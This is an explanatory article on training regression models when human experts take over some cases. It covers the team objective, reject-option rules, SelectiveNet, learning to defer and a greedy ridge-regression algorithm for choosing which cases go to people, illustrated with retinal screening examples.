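# Training regression models when people will take over some cases

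## The problem: a model that predicts only some of the cases

A regression model predicts a number from the recorded facts of a case. It might predict a flat's rent from its floor area, or score the severity of a disease from a photograph of an eye. Researchers usually fit such a model as if it will predict every future case. In practice, people often handle some cases themselves, because the model does badly on them or because a mistake would have serious consequences. Since about 2019, a small body of research has examined whether this division of labour should change what the model learns.

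Eye screening is a good example of the problem. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from high blood sugar, is a leading cause of blindness, and doctors can treat it if they catch it early. Screening programmes produce more photographs than specialists have time to read. Subash (2026), in *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness*, reports that software in Oman's national programme has analysed more than 43,000 retinal images and picked out about 30% of patients for a specialist. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, European programmes increasingly favour this arrangement, and early data from a Scottish pilot suggest it can cut human grading by 40–50%.

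Having people review fewer cases can mean that more true cases are missed. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a workflow on 6,904 past photographs. Commercial software cleared the images it classed as negative, and specialists read the rest. For diabetic retinopathy, specialists read only 7–8% of the images, but the share of true cases found fell from 91.7% to 88.4% because nobody looked at the images the software had cleared.

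These are yes-or-no decisions, but predicting a severity score from the same kind of photograph is a regression problem. *Regression Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2019) used about 400 retinal images, each of which an expert had scored for bleeding on a five-point scale. Suppose a clinic has 400 such images to score and its specialists have time for 40.

A model that beats the specialists on average may still do worse than they do on some images. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports error rates in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy of roughly 5.5% for doctors, 4% for an algorithm that handled every image, and 3.5% when the doctors and the algorithm divided the work. Some of the drop from 4% to 3.5% came from giving the hard images more doctors' readings. The algorithm had been trained on all the images in the ordinary way, so none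 of the drop came from training it for its share of the work.

### Fitting a model to numbers

To build a regression model, an analyst chooses a kind of function, a way to score its mistakes, and a procedure for finding the function with the best score. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) uses the example of six flats near Beihang University, each with a floor area x and a monthly rent y. The best straight line for these flats is y = 82.6x + 228.4, so each extra square metre adds about 83 yuan to the predicted rent. The set of functions that training can choose from is called the *model class*. In this example it is all straight lines, y = wx + b. A neural network offers a much larger class.

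"Best" means lowest *squared loss*. If the true value is y and the prediction is ŷ, the squared loss is (ŷ − y)², and training finds the line with the smallest average loss over the six flats. Squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight. The fitted line misses the rent of the 78-square-metre flat by about 70 yuan and that of the 52-square-metre flat by about 720. The second miss is ten times the first, so it adds a hundred times as much loss, about half the total for all six flats.

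Much of the later theory relies on another property of squared loss. When several cases share the same x but differ in y, the single prediction with the lowest squared loss is the average of their y values. This average, taken at each x, is the *conditional mean*. No function of x has a lower expected squared loss than the conditional mean, though a given model class may not contain it.

An image can supply thousands of features, and a linear model then needs a coefficient for each. If the features nearly duplicate one another, or outnumber the cases, very different sets of coefficients fit the training data about equally well, and accidents of the sample decide between them. *Ridge regression* adds a charge for large coefficients. It minimises

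Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λ‖w‖²

where w is the list of coefficients, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares and λ is a number that the analyst sets. A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains what this costs and buys: the estimates acquire a bias toward zero, but they vary less from one sample to the next. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the exchange as a small amount of bias for a potentially substantial cut in variance. Analysts typically leave the constant term b out of the penalty.

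The ridge problem also has an explicit solution, w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the cases and I is the identity matrix. Refitting therefore takes one calculation instead of a long search, which helps when comparing many ways of dividing the cases between a model and a person.

### Where full automation comes in

No person appears in any of this. *Full automation*, the assumption that the model will predict every case, enters through the average. In Wang and Ji's general form, the training loss is

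(1/M) Σ L(ŷₘ, yₘ)

where M is the number of training cases and L is the loss on one of them. Every case carries the weight 1/M. The same average comes back at the end, when the analyst sets some cases aside and reports the mean squared error over all of them. An image that a specialist is certain to read counts, both times, as much as an image that only the model will score.

Raghu and colleagues objected that discussions of automation tacitly assume "we will automate all instances or none". De and colleagues extended this objection to training, because the models then in use had been trained as though they would make every decision. Minimising the plain average error over all cases is right if the model will work alone. If 40 of the 400 images will go to specialists, that average also includes the model's errors on those 40, which the clinic does not need to measure.

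### The team objective

The clinic needs the final scores to be accurate, whoever gives them. Let m(x) be the model's prediction. Let π(x) be the *hand-over rule*, a function that returns 1 if a case goes to a person and 0 if the model keeps it. Let c(x, y) be the *human error*, the expected loss of the person's prediction on that case. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, choose the model and the rule together so as to minimise the team's average loss, which for squared loss is

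L(π, m) = E[ (1 − π(x)) · (m(x) − y)² + π(x) · c(x, y) ]

Here E denotes the average over all cases. The formula counts only the model's loss on kept cases and only the person's loss on handed-over cases. If π(x) is 0 everywhere, it becomes the ordinary training objective. Papers also use the terms deferring, rejecting, outsourcing and triage. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), for instance, gives the same two-part loss under the name "learning to defer".

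The human error has to be the average loss across the predictions people might make, not the loss of their average prediction. Suppose an image has a true severity of 3, and half the specialists would score it 2 and half 4. Their average score is correct, but whichever specialist gets the image will be off by one, so the human error is 1. Okati and colleagues prove that using the average prediction in the objective gives a biased estimate of the team's loss wherever experts disagree.

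The formula puts no limit on the specialists' time. If the specialists are more accurate than the model on every image, it is best to give them every image. Researchers add a limit in one of two forms.

The first is a *budget*, a cap on the number or share of cases that may go to people. Okati and colleagues require that the average of π(x) be at most b. De and colleagues hand over at most n training cases, and they minimize the human error on those cases plus the squared loss and a ridge penalty for each kept case. Raghu and colleagues cap units of effort instead, so several doctors can read one difficult image.

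The second form is a *fixed cost*. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assigns the same constant cost to every handed-over case, whatever the person would have predicted. This removes the need to measure human error, but it also discards information. Under a fixed cost, an image that both the model and the specialists would predict badly looks like an obvious one to hand over. With a measured human error, it might be better to leave that image with the model and use the specialists' time on others.

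Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, point out that setting a price does not control the share of cases people receive, which can become arbitrarily large. They prefer to fix the share in advance, as a budget. In their idealised setting, where the predictor can be any function, the two forms give the same result: under a mild continuity condition, each cap corresponds to a price at which exactly that share of cases goes to people. The clinic with time for 40 images knows its cap and would have to work out the price. A company that pays outside experts per reading knows its price instead.

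*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) combines the two forms. Its loss on a handed-over case is the expert's squared error plus a consultation fee, which may differ from case to case.

### Four cases

A toy example separates the effect of handing a case to a person from the effect of training the model with that handover in mind. The model must predict the same number for all four cases, whose true values are 10, 11, 12 and 31. A person would have a squared error of 1 on any of the cases, but has time to take over only one.

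The constant prediction that minimizes squared loss is the average, so a model trained on all four values predicts 16. The person then takes over the case with value 31, where the model's error is largest. The analyst either keeps the model as it is or refits it to the other three values.

| | Model's output | Model's error on kept cases | Human error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps all four | 16 | 36 + 25 + 16 + 225 = 302 | 0 | 302 |
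| Person takes the 31, no retraining | 16 | 36 + 25 + 16 = 77 | 1 | 78 |
| Person takes the 31, model retrained | 11 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 3 |

Handing over the 31 accounts for 224 of the 299 points of improvement. But the model then fits the remaining cases poorly. Its output of 16 was pulled up by the 31, which it no longer has to predict, and is higher than all three remaining values. Retraining reduces the total from 78 to 3.

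The usual test, which scores each model on all four cases, would lead an analyst to choose the wrong model. The retrained model has an error of 1 + 0 + 1 + 400 = 402, against 302 for the original, but it performs better when a person takes over some of the cases.

With a cap of one, the person should take the 31, which has the largest error whether the model outputs 16 or 11. The choice is harder without a cap. The person's error of 1 is smaller than the 16-model's error on every case, so the best split for that model gives the person all four. The total error is then 4, and the model has no cases left to retrain on. But the total falls to 2.5 if the model outputs 11.5 and keeps the 11 and the 12, while the person takes the 10 and the 31. Choosing which cases the 16-model should give up does not lead to this split.

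A fixed cost can mislead in the other direction, by making a worthwhile hand-over look wasteful. If each hand-over costs 250, handing over the 31 seems to cost more than it saves, because the 16-model's error on it is only 225. The model therefore keeps the 31, and the total stays at 302. But the 31 also pulls the model away from the other three values. If the 31 is handed over and the model is retrained on those three, its error on them is only 2, and the total falls to 2 + 250 = 252.

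The best model depends on which cases people take, and the best way to split the cases depends on the model. De and colleagues describe this circularity in their work on training ridge regression while also choosing the cases for people. For any given split, a formula gives the best coefficients, but the number of possible splits grows very quickly with the number of cases. Four cases can be split in 16 ways, which is few enough to check by hand. A clinic choosing 40 images out of 400 has more than 10⁵⁵ possible choices.

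The drop from 302 to 3 depends on both the split and the fact that the model in this example can output only one number. Suppose the 31 belongs to a photograph with visible bleeding and the other three values to photographs without. A model that could output a separate number for each kind of photograph would output 31 for the first and 11 for the rest. Deleting the 31 from its training data would not change its predictions for the other three.

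The photographs must differ in some visible way like this, because the hand-over rule is a function of x. If all four were identical, no rule could send the 31 to the specialist and keep the rest. The rule therefore uses information that the model cannot use, because the model can only predict a constant. The 75 points gained from retraining may come from planning for the split, or they may only make up for a model class that was too small. Li and colleagues study the second possibility using a condition they call weak realizability, which holds when the class contains the conditional mean. A severity model for retinal images is far more flexible than a constant but may still be unable to fit every photograph, and we can't tell from a four-number example how much such a model would gain from retraining.

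## Before 2020: rejecting cases at a fixed cost, and handing them over after training

Research on models that reject some cases began with character recognition. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should reject a character instead of naming it, if every rejection carries the same penalty. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits the 1957 paper with the best rule for a capped rejection rate as well. In this theory, nobody predicts the rejected cases, and researchers call the choice to accept the penalty the *reject option*.

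Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs r. If the most probable character has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Chow's rule is to name the character when 1 − p is at most r and to refuse otherwise. If a scan shows an O with probability 0.7 and a Q with probability 0.3, answering "O" has an expected cost of 0.3, so the machine should refuse if a refusal costs 0.2 and answer if it costs 0.4. With only two possible answers, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so the machine should never refuse when r is above 1/2.

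In some applications nobody can say what r should be. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the analyst sets the highest acceptable error on kept cases, then keeps as many cases as that limit allows. Researchers usually call the share of kept cases *coverage* and the average loss on them *risk*, as in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026).

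### The rule for squared loss

Denis and colleagues carried Chow's rule over to regression in 2020, noting that almost nobody had studied rejection there. Their objective is the team objective with a fixed cost r in place of the human error:

E[ (1 − π(x)) · (m(x) − y)² + π(x) · r ]

To find the best model and the best rule, take all the cases that share one x. Write μ(x) for their conditional mean and σ²(x) for their *conditional variance*, the average squared distance of y from μ(x). The expected loss of predicting m(x) for these cases splits into two parts:

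E[ (m(x) − y)² | x ] = (m(x) − μ(x))² + σ²(x)

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2(m(x) − μ(x))(μ(x) − y), but this averages to zero because y averages to μ(x). Training can reduce only the squared gap between m(x) and μ(x), which vanishes when the model predicts the conditional mean. A kept case then costs σ²(x) on average, and a rejected case costs r. The best policy is therefore to

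- predict μ(x) where σ²(x) ≤ r, and
- reject where σ²(x) > r.

The rejection cost determines which cases the model keeps, but it does not affect the prediction for a kept case. In the idealised setting where an analyst can fit any function, the model should learn the conditional mean at every rejection cost, just as it should under full automation.

For example, the rule might be applied to 100 retinal photographs, of which 80 are sharp and 20 are blurred. The model can tell only whether a photograph is blurred. Half the sharp photographs have a true severity of 1 and half have 2, so their conditional mean is 1.5 and their variance is 0.25. Half the blurred ones have a true severity of 1 and half have 4, so their conditional mean is 2.5 and their variance is 2.25. The table gives the total expected cost of three policies at three rejection costs.

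| Price of a rejection | Keep all | Reject the blurred | Reject all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65 | 22 | **10** |
| 1 | 65 | **40** | 100 |
| 3 | **65** | 80 | 300 |

The model predicts 1.5 for any sharp photograph it keeps, whatever the price. But a model that could output only one constant would gain from retraining. In the four-case example, if the clinic rejects the blurred photographs, refitting the constant to the sharp ones cuts the total loss on the sharp ones from 23.2 to 20.

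The same photographs show why the budget version needs a continuity condition. Suppose specialists have time for only ten photographs. They should take ten of the blurred ones, but no cut-off on the variance selects exactly ten, because the rule rejects all 20 if the cut-off is below 2.25 and none if it is above. Denis and colleagues rule out such ties by assuming that σ²(x) has a continuous distribution, so that no sizeable group of cases has the same variance. If people may take a share ε of the cases, the cut-off can then be set so that a share 1 − ε of cases have a variance below it.

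### Why regression needs a second estimate

A classifier's output is enough to apply this rule. If an outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its conditional mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). A probability of 0.98 implies a variance of about 0.02, and a probability of 0.5 implies the maximum, 0.25. Applying a threshold to the variance is the same as applying one to the probability, as Chow did.

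A regression model that predicts a severity of 2.5 doesn't indicate how much the true scores vary around that number. Cases with this prediction may have true scores of 2 and 3, or of 1 and 4, so the analyst has to estimate the variance separately.

Denis and colleagues do this by running regression twice. They first fit a predictor to all the labelled cases, then fit a second regression that predicts the first one's squared error from x. The second regression's output is the estimate of σ²(x). Finally, they compute this estimate for a separate set of cases and set the cut-off so that a share ε of the estimates falls above it. This last step doesn't need the true values, so it can use photographs that nobody has scored.

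The nearest-neighbour version predicts the average y of the k labelled cases most similar to the new case, and estimates the variance as the average of those neighbours' squared errors. Nearby cases often get exactly the same variance estimate, so the method adds a tiny random number to each estimate to break ties.

The method's excess risk over the ideal policy has two sources. One is the squared gap between the predictor and the conditional mean on the kept cases. The other is misallocation, where each case on the wrong side of the cut-off adds the distance between its variance and the cut-off. Confusing two cases near the cut-off therefore adds little, but keeping a very noisy case adds a lot. Denis and colleagues prove that the excess risk shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the estimates of the conditional mean and variance both converge to the truth. The share of rejected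 cases misses its target by an amount of order 1/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled cases.

They also bound how fast the excess cost falls for nearest neighbours. The part of the bound that comes from estimating the conditional mean shrinks like n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of labelled cases and d the number of features. Ten times as much data cuts this part roughly in half with five features, but by less than a tenth with 50.

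They tested the procedure with nearest neighbours, random forests (averages over many decision trees) and support vector machines. The two datasets were 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections and 546 measurements of how toxic chemicals are to a species of fish. They used half of each dataset to fit the two regressions, a fifth to set the cut-off and the rest to test, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The share of rejected cases was close to its target throughout. On the wing data, rejecting half the cases halved the random forest's squared error on the remaining cases.

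On the fish data, however, the support vector machine's error did not fall steadily as it rejected more cases. Denis and colleagues suspected the variance estimate. When they kept the machine's predictions but took the variances from a random forest, the error fell as expected. The predictions were the same, so the problem had been in choosing which cases to reject.

A good variance estimate still misses some cases that deserve a person's attention. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish rejection for ambiguity from rejection for novelty. Conditional variance measures ambiguity, the spread of y among cases that look alike. A photograph from an unfamiliar camera is novel, and a regression on past errors may assign it a low variance because the past data contain nothing similar. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression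 with reject option*, extend the fixed-share approach to models that predict a whole distribution instead of one number. They also reject the most uncertain cases, but they too estimate that uncertainty from past data.

### SelectiveNet: learning what to keep while learning to predict

A neural network for regression also gives no measure of confidence in its predictions. One remedy, Monte Carlo dropout, runs each case through the network many times, sometimes hundreds, with random units switched off, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, proposed a network that learns during training which cases to hand over and needs only one pass per prediction.

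They use a story about an exam to argue for training on the split. The exam will have ten questions, one on each topic of a course, and students may choose any five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice should do better. The analogy holds if study time is limited, since a student with unlimited time would lose nothing by studying all ten topics. For a model, limited study time means that fitting the hard cases worsens its fit on the easy ones.

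In SelectiveNet, a shared body of layers turns the input into features, and three separate output layers, or heads, use them.

- The *prediction head* outputs m(x), the number that the system will report.
- The *selection head* outputs a keep score k(x) between 0 and 1. In use, the system keeps a case if the score is above 0.5. After this cut-off, k(x) is the reverse of the hand-over rule, 1 − π(x).
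- The *auxiliary head* outputs another prediction of y. It plays a part in training only.

The analyst chooses a target share t of cases to keep. The loss on kept cases is then

L_kept = Σ k(xᵢ)(m(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² / Σ k(xᵢ) + 32 · max(0, t − k̄)²

where k̄ is the average keep score. The fraction is a weighted average of the squared errors, so a case with a score near 0 has almost no influence on it. On its own, this fraction would reward keeping only a handful of very easy cases. The penalty prevents this by growing whenever the average score drops below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the multiplier 32 because it was large enough to hold the network near its target.

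The auxiliary head has an ordinary loss, L_all, the plain average squared error over every training case. The network minimises a mixture of the two:

L = α · L_kept + (1 − α) · L_all

Geifman and El-Yaniv set α = 0.5 in all their experiments. They consider the auxiliary head essential. Early in training the features are still poor, so the keep scores are a poor guide to which cases will turn out to be easy. Without L_all, the network would concentrate on an arbitrary subset of the data and overfit to it. Li and colleagues later cited this danger as a reason to be cautious about training on part of the data. At the other extreme, Geifman and El-Yaniv report that a very small α also gives poor results on kept cases.

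After training, the share of cases the network keeps does not exactly match the target. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with a target of 75% kept 80% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by replacing the 0.5 cut-off with one set using unlabelled data, much as Denis and colleagues set theirs.

This correction also made it possible to test whether the share a network trains for matters. They trained networks for different target shares, then adjusted the cut-offs to test each network at the other shares too. When keeping 70% of the CIFAR-10 images, the network trained for 70% misclassified 0.32% of the images it kept, and the one trained for 90% misclassified 0.51%. But when keeping 80%, the network trained for 90% did slightly better than the one trained for 80%, at 0.79% against 0.86%. Each figure is an average of only three runs.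 A mismatch between the share used in training and the share kept in use seems to raise the error rate noticeably only when it is large.

SelectiveNet's internal features also suggest that planning for rejection changed what the network learned. In a two-dimensional plot of the features of a CIFAR-10 network trained to accept 70% of images, the rejected images of aeroplanes, ships and birds were mixed together. An ordinary network still separated its classes fairly well among the images it was least sure of. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that SelectiveNet does not waste capacity on telling apart images that it will not classify.

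Their evidence for regression is thinner, consisting of one dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, where the task is to predict strength from age and ingredients. The largest gain came at 70% coverage, where SelectiveNet's squared error was 27.9, 17% lower than the 33.7 of a dropout network trained on all cases. The paper's text puts the gains at 27–30%, apparently by mistaking squared errors for percentages. The two networks also rejected different samples, so the gain could come from better choices of which samples to keep as well as from training for the split between kept and rejected samples.

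### Putting the person's errors into the loss

SelectiveNet makes no prediction on a rejected case, but in a clinic or a court, somebody still has to decide. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the constant cost of a rejection with the loss from that person's decision, and called this *learning to defer*.

Their example is skin cancer. A model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even worse at them. For a disease the doctor knows well, the model should hand over even cases it is fairly confident about.

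Madras and colleagues prove that Chow's setting is a special case of theirs. If a person's loss is the same number a on every case, and each hand-over adds a fee f, then every hand-over has a fixed cost of a + f. The two objectives differ only when the person is better at some cases than at others.

They compared two ways of building such a system for yes-or-no decisions:

- *Thresholds added after training.* An ordinary classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. The analyst then searches for a lower and an upper threshold, and the system hands over every case whose score lies between them.
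- *End-to-end training.* A neural network learns the prediction and the probability of handing over together. For each training case, a random draw from that probability decides whether the model's loss or the person's loss counts.

Thresholds on the score treat any two cases with the same score alike, so they cannot account for a person being reliable for some groups and unreliable for others. The end-to-end rule takes x as an input and can treat those cases differently. When the person was accurate for all groups, the two methods performed similarly, and Madras and colleagues reported results for the simpler one.

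Madras and colleagues used real records but simulated people in their experiments. One dataset, COMPAS, covers criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend. The simulated decision-maker was another classifier, whose inputs also included whether the defendant had reoffended violently. Its error rate was 24%, against 29% for the baseline model. To imitate an inconsistent person, they then flipped each of its decisions on defendants below the average age with a probability of 30%. This made it less accurate overall than the model.

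Even so, the best results came from combining the two. The deferring model handed over more of the older defendants, on whom the simulated person was reliable, and fewer of the younger ones. At every hand-over rate, it was more accurate than a model trained with a constant cost. This supports including the human error in the loss, but doesn't isolate the effect on the predictor, because the two systems also handed over different cases. A real judge's mistakes may also be much harder to predict from the record than flipped decisions in one age group.

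### Training on everything, then ranking the cases

Raghu and colleagues used a simpler method, with real doctors' grades. They trained a neural network on all their retinal photographs, most of which had grades from one to three doctors. Then, without training it further, they studied only which images to give it. The task was to decide whether a patient had *referable* retinopathy, grade 3 or above on a five-grade scale, and so needed a specialist. They tested on a smaller set of photographs, for which several doctors had discussed each image and agreed on a final grade.

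They rank images by the model's expected error minus the doctors' and give doctors the images with the largest differences. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of error on one image and doctors have a 35% chance, while on a second image the model has a 20% chance and doctors have a 5% chance. If doctors take only one of these images, ranking by the model's error alone would give them the first, on which they do worse than the model, whereas ranking by the difference gives them the second and lowers the expected error on it by 15 percentage points.

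The main network's error and the doctors' error are both unknown for a new image, so Raghu and colleagues trained two small additional networks on the main network's features. One predicts whether the main network's decision will match the doctors' grades. The other predicts whether the doctors will disagree among themselves, as a proxy for their error. Doctors who all make the same mistake would look reliable by this measure.

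Doctors had a lower chance of error than the model on only about 5% of the test images. Assigning each image to whichever was less likely to be wrong could therefore bring only a limited improvement without the extra readings mentioned earlier.

Raghu and colleagues also found that the model made no errors on the 44% of test images ranked most suitable for it. A clinic that considers a machine's mistake far worse than a doctor's could still leave many of these to the model. The error-free share was smaller on another set of images with noisier grades.

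Raghu and colleagues also tried ranking cases by m(x)(1 − m(x)), where m(x) is the network's probability that the patient needs a specialist. This is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so the ranking amounts to Chow's approach with no model of the doctors. It beat both full automation and doctors alone, and gave an error-free share of 35%. Ranking by estimates of both errors did better, and ranking by the true errors, which are known only in hindsight, did better still. They concluded that improving the hand-over rule might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

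### Did earlier systems train for full automation?

De and colleagues presented their method as a break with this literature. They wrote that earlier systems for deferring decisions don't include a human decision-maker whose errors are modeled, and that the classifiers in those systems are "trained to predict the labels of all samples in the training set". They also make the criticism about training of Raghu and colleagues, and in that case it is accurate.

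But the claim about training is too broad for SelectiveNet, which is on their list of earlier systems. SelectiveNet's prediction head learns only from L_kept, in which a case with a keep score near 0 hardly counts. The claim is partly true of the shared body, because half of the total loss comes from L_all, which covers every case. However, the auxiliary head that L_all trains is not used to make predictions after training. The list also includes a 2016 paper by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, which Geifman and El-Yaniv credit with first proposing to learn the predictor and the selection function together.

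The claim about the missing person is true of SelectiveNet, which could predict numbers but had no person in its loss. It is not true of the system by Madras and colleagues, whom De and colleagues do not cite. The end-to-end version of Madras and colleagues' system counted the person's loss on each handed-over case and left that case out of the predictor's loss, so it fully trained the predictor for the split, but only for yes-or-no decisions. None of these systems trained a regression model around the errors that a particular person would make.

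## 2019–2021: ridge regression trained together with the choice of cases for people

De and colleagues presented a method for training ridge regression together with the choice of cases for people at the AAAI conference in 2020, and an extended version with Nastaran Okati followed in 2021. The method requires the human error on every training case.

### The objective

Suppose there are N training cases, and case i has features xᵢ, true value yᵢ and human error cᵢ. Let S be the set of cases that go to people and K the set that the model keeps. De and colleagues look for the set S, with at most n cases, and the coefficients w that minimise

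ℓ(w, S) = Σ_{i in S} cᵢ + Σ_{i in K} [ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λ‖w‖² ]

This is the team objective, summed over the training cases, plus a ridge penalty. The penalty is inside the second sum, so it is added once for every case the model keeps, whereas ordinary ridge regression adds λ‖w‖² only once. Dividing the second sum by the number of kept cases gives the average squared error plus λ‖w‖², so the balance between fit and penalty does not depend on how many cases the model keeps. If the penalty were added only once, it would have more influence on a model with ten cases than on one with 400.

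The objective adds a penalty of λ‖w‖² for each case the model predicts and none for cases people predict. Handing a case to a person therefore removes one λ‖w‖² term from the total, however accurate the person is. Several of the theoretical results below depend on this.

For any fixed split, the best coefficients come from the usual ridge formula, with λ multiplied by the number of kept cases, k:

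w(S) = (XᵀX + λkI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X and y contain only the kept cases. Substituting these coefficients into the loss leaves an expression that depends on S alone:

ℓ(S) = Σ_{i in S} cᵢ + yᵀy − yᵀX(XᵀX + λkI)⁻¹Xᵀy

If the model keeps no cases, ℓ(S) is the total human error. The regression no longer appears in the problem, which leaves a *set function*, a function that takes a set of cases and returns a number.

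The earlier example, with the values 10, 11, 12 and 31 and a human error of 1, becomes a problem of this kind if every case has the single feature 1. With λ = 0.02, the model's output is the average of the values left to the model, divided by 1.02. Under full automation, the values sum to 64 and their squares to 1,326, so the loss is 1,326 − 64²/4.08 = 322.08. If the person takes the 31, the other values sum to 33 and their squares to 365, so the loss is 1 + 365 − 33²/3.06 = 10.12.

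### Why the best split is hard to find

Computing ℓ(S) for one split is easy, but De and colleagues prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

Their proof uses the special case where people make no errors, so every cᵢ is 0, and λ is also 0. It assumes that a linear function gives the true values exactly, except for up to n that have been corrupted. Handing over a case then adds nothing to the loss, so the problem is to choose n cases to drop and fit ordinary least squares to the rest. The loss reaches zero when the dropped cases include all the corrupted ones. An algorithm that solved the hand-over problem would therefore also solve *robust least squares*, the problem of fitting a linear function when a few unknown points are wrong.

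In *Consistent Robust Regression*, Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues describe robust least squares as NP-hard in general. Statisticians call this problem *least trimmed squares*, which minimises the sum of the h smallest squared errors. In *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute*, Bernholt (2005) also shows that it is hard.

The difficulty depends on the number of features. For any fitted line, the h closest points lie in a band around it, and a few points on the band's edges are enough to fix the band's position. An algorithm can therefore search the possible bands instead of all possible subsets. Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator*, use this idea to solve the problem exactly in time proportional to N² with one feature and N^(p+2) with p features, for p of 2 or more. That is polynomial in N for any fixed p, but it is little help to a clinic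 with 400 images and 50 features, where N^(p+2) is about 10¹³⁵, far more than the number of ways to choose 40 of the 400 images.

Recent solvers do much better than these worst-case figures suggest. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, Gómez and Mazumder, 2026) fits a ridge regression that can exclude any point by adding a fixed amount to the objective, which caps each point's loss at that amount. On synthetic data with 5,000 points and 20 features, the solver came within 1% of the best possible value in a minute. Similar exact solvers had previously handled about 100 points. The problem is nearly the same as handing over cases when each one adds a fixed amount to the objective, except that the ridge penalty counts only once rather than once per case. The solver relies on flat boundaries between the coefficients for which a point is worth keeping and those for which it is not. De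 and colleagues' per-case penalty makes these boundaries curved, so the method cannot be applied directly to their problem.

### How this differs from removing outliers

Dropping badly fitting points is as old as least squares. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, quote Legendre's advice from 1805 to reject equations with very large errors "as coming from too faulty experiments". Their algorithm fits a line, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits to those points and repeats.

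The hand-over problem uses the mathematics of robust regression but has a different aim. In robust regression, the excluded values are wrong, and the analyst wants to recover the line that would have fitted the data without them. In the hand-over problem, the 31 may be an accurate score for a severe case. A person still has to predict it, and their error counts in the total.

The person's error can therefore change which case should be handed over. Suppose the person's squared error on the 31 were 400 instead of 1. An outlier method would still drop the 31, but handing it to the person would now give a loss of 409.12, which is worse than full automation. Handing over the 10 would give a loss of 274.06, so with a budget of one, the person should take the 10.

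The problem also resembles active learning, where an analyst with a limited labelling budget picks which cases to label. The goal there is a model that predicts well on every future case. In De and colleagues' problem, the analyst already has all the labels, and the model needs to predict well only on cases similar to those assigned to it.

### The greedy algorithm

De and colleagues' algorithm hands over one case at a time:

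1. Start with the model keeping every case.
2. For each case the model still has, work out the loss if that case went to a person and the model were refitted to the others.
3. Hand over the case that gives the lowest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until n cases have gone, then return the set S and the coefficients w(S).

In the four-case example, the first step compares the losses from handing over each case: 274.06 for the 10, 288.03 for the 11, 299.34 for the 12 and 10.12 for the 31. It hands over the 31, which gives the lowest loss. In the second step, the loss would be 7.69 for handing over the 10, 8.75 for the 11 and 6.82 for the 12, so that step hands over the 12. Without the ridge penalty, the 10 and the 12 would tie. The penalty favors handing over the 12 because keeping the smaller values allows a smaller coefficient.

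In the table, the algorithm continues until the person has every case. The last column is the sum of the model's and the person's squared errors, without the ridge penalty.

| Cases handed over | Model's output | Loss ℓ(S) | Squared errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.69 | 322.08 | 302.39 |
| 31 | 10.78 | 10.12 | 3.14 |
| 31, 12 | 10.29 | 6.82 | 2.58 |
| 31, 12, 11 | 9.80 | 4.96 | 3.04 |
| All four | – | 4.00 | 4.00 |

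Each of the n steps solves up to N regressions, and solving one takes time proportional to Nd², where d is the number of features. The total running time is therefore O(nd²N²). For 400 images, 50 features and 40 hand-overs, this is roughly 16 billion basic operations, which a computer can manage easily. But doubling the training set while handing over the same share of it multiplies the time by eight.

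This figure applies if the algorithm solves every regression from scratch, which it doesn't have to do. All the candidates in one step share the same penalty λ(k − 1), and their matrices XᵀX differ only by the one case removed. The algorithm can therefore invert a single matrix per step and adjust the inverse for each candidate, which takes little computation. For a given number of hand-overs, the total amount of computation then grows in proportion to N.

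The greedy algorithm finds the best split for every budget in the four-case example, but it can do much worse than the best split on other data because it never takes a case back from the person. Suppose the values are 10, 11, 28, 32 and 35, with the same λ and human error, and the person has time for three cases. The best split leaves the 10 and the 11 with the model, for a loss of 7.82. The algorithm instead hands over the 10 first, because it is furthest from the average of all five values. It then hands over the 11 and the 35, for a loss of 46.29.

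### When every hand-over lowers the loss

De and colleagues prove a limit on how badly the greedy algorithm can do, provided that the data satisfy two conditions for some number γ between 0 and 1:

- cᵢ < γyᵢ² for every case, and
- λ > γ/(1 − γ) · max ‖xᵢ‖², where the maximum is over all training cases.

Under the first condition, a person's typical error must be less than √γ times the true value. If γ is 0.04, for example, people must usually come within 20% of the true value. The second condition sets a minimum for the ridge penalty that rises with γ, so a less accurate person requires a larger penalty on the model.

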